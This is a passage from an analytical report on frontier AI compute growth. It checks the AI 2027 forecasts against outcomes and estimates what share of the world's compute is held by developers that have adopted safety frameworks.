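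OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to keep expanding their compute. OpenAI told investors in a memo that it had identified over 8 gigawatts of capacity and was planning 30 by 2030, according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. A July 2026 presentation put its spending on compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Its target five months earlier was around $600 billion, but Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that the two figures may not cover the same things. Anthropic's amended prospectus lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

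These are plans and contracts, not existing chips, and OpenAI's own presentation projects that the company will spend $278 billion more than it takes in by the end of 2030. Its revenue would have to rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. Recent growth makes that more plausible than it sounds. The two companies' combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026).

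Even if the money arrives, growth at this pace cannot last long. Going from 1.9 gigawatts to 30 in five years is growth of about 74% a year, whereas OpenAI's power capacity had been tripling annually. Epoch AI considers a slowdown likely because the leading developers can outgrow the industry only while they use a modest part of the world's chips and can take capacity that would have gone to others. Once there is no more capacity to take, they can grow only as fast as total production. Quadrupling every year would then require the industry's capital spending, already close to $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually.

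### The AI 2027 forecast against the record

Dean published his forecast in April 2025, so it can now be checked against a year and a half of evidence. He expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it to grow too.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome or latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million |
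| Leading company, late 2025 | 9% of 18 million, or 1.6 million H100e | 1.74 million (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's compute spending, 2025 | $12.5–16 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Leading company's compute spending, 2026 | $30–40 billion | $50 billion planned |
| xAI's growth during 2025 | 1.3 million H100e | About 0.4 million |
| Largest training run by mid-2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) |

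Dean's forecasts of the totals were close, and if anything too low. At 2.6-fold growth, the world stock would have passed the 40 million he forecast for December 2026 some months early. He also expected a leading company to start building its own data centres in late 2026 or 2027, and Forlini reports that Anthropic's prospectus contains such plans.

He was furthest off on xAI and on the largest training run. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* judged compute growth "mostly on pace", with the largest run as a possible exception. Its best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than GPT-4.5, but it stressed that this was very uncertain. Overall, progress on AI 2027's quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, so compute was one of the scenario's better predictions.

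For the covered share, the forecast of who uses the chips matters more than the totals. Dean gave the five American developers 21% of the world's compute at the end of 2024 and 65% at the end of 2027. Over the same period Chinese work on advanced AI would go from about 3% to 12%. If only these two groups count, the five developers' share drifts down:

21 ÷ (21 + 3) ≈ 88%, then 65 ÷ (65 + 12) ≈ 84%

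The share could fall slightly even while the five tripled their portion of the world's chips. The 12% was based on the assumption that China would keep about an eighth of the world's compute and put nearly all of it into one national effort. China probably held closer to 8% at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, so 84% looks somewhat too low.

### How large an uncommitted entrant would have to be

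The covered share falls below 80% once uncommitted compute exceeds a quarter of committed compute. Committed developers had 6.13 million H100e at the end of 2025, so the threshold was about 1.53 million. To reach it alone, an uncommitted entrant would have needed almost as much compute as Google DeepMind had. But under the framework rule, Chinese developers' compute already counted for about 1.0 million of the uncommitted total, which left 0.53 million. xAI had more than that, so one more company that grew as large and as fast as xAI, without a framework, would have pushed the share below 80%.

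The threshold rises with the committed developers' growth. The table is based on the assumption that Chinese compute grows 2.6-fold in 2026, like the industry's, which is probably an overestimate given the export controls.

| Date and assumption | Committed (millions of H100e) | Uncommitted total at 80% | Room left after Chinese compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 6.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| End of 2026, the five grow with the industry | 15.9 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
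| End of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic grow fourfold | 19.5 | 4.9 | 2.3 |

At a GB200's efficiency, 1.4 to 2.3 million H100e would need 1.1 to 1.9 gigawatts. No laboratory outside China that lacks a framework is known to have close to that much. Thinking Machines' full gigawatt would come near the lower figure, but deliveries are due to start only in 2027, when the threshold will have risen again. Adding FutureSearch's medians for Discovery Loop and Reflection AI brings the total for the three developers to 1.33 gigawatts. OpenAI forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12, the share would still be 90% with these three included, even if OpenAI were the only committed developer counted.

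An existing developer could lower the share much faster by dropping its framework. With Chinese compute counted, the December 2025 share would have been below 80% if any one of the five had done so. It would have been 77% if xAI, the smallest, had dropped its framework, and 62% if OpenAI had.
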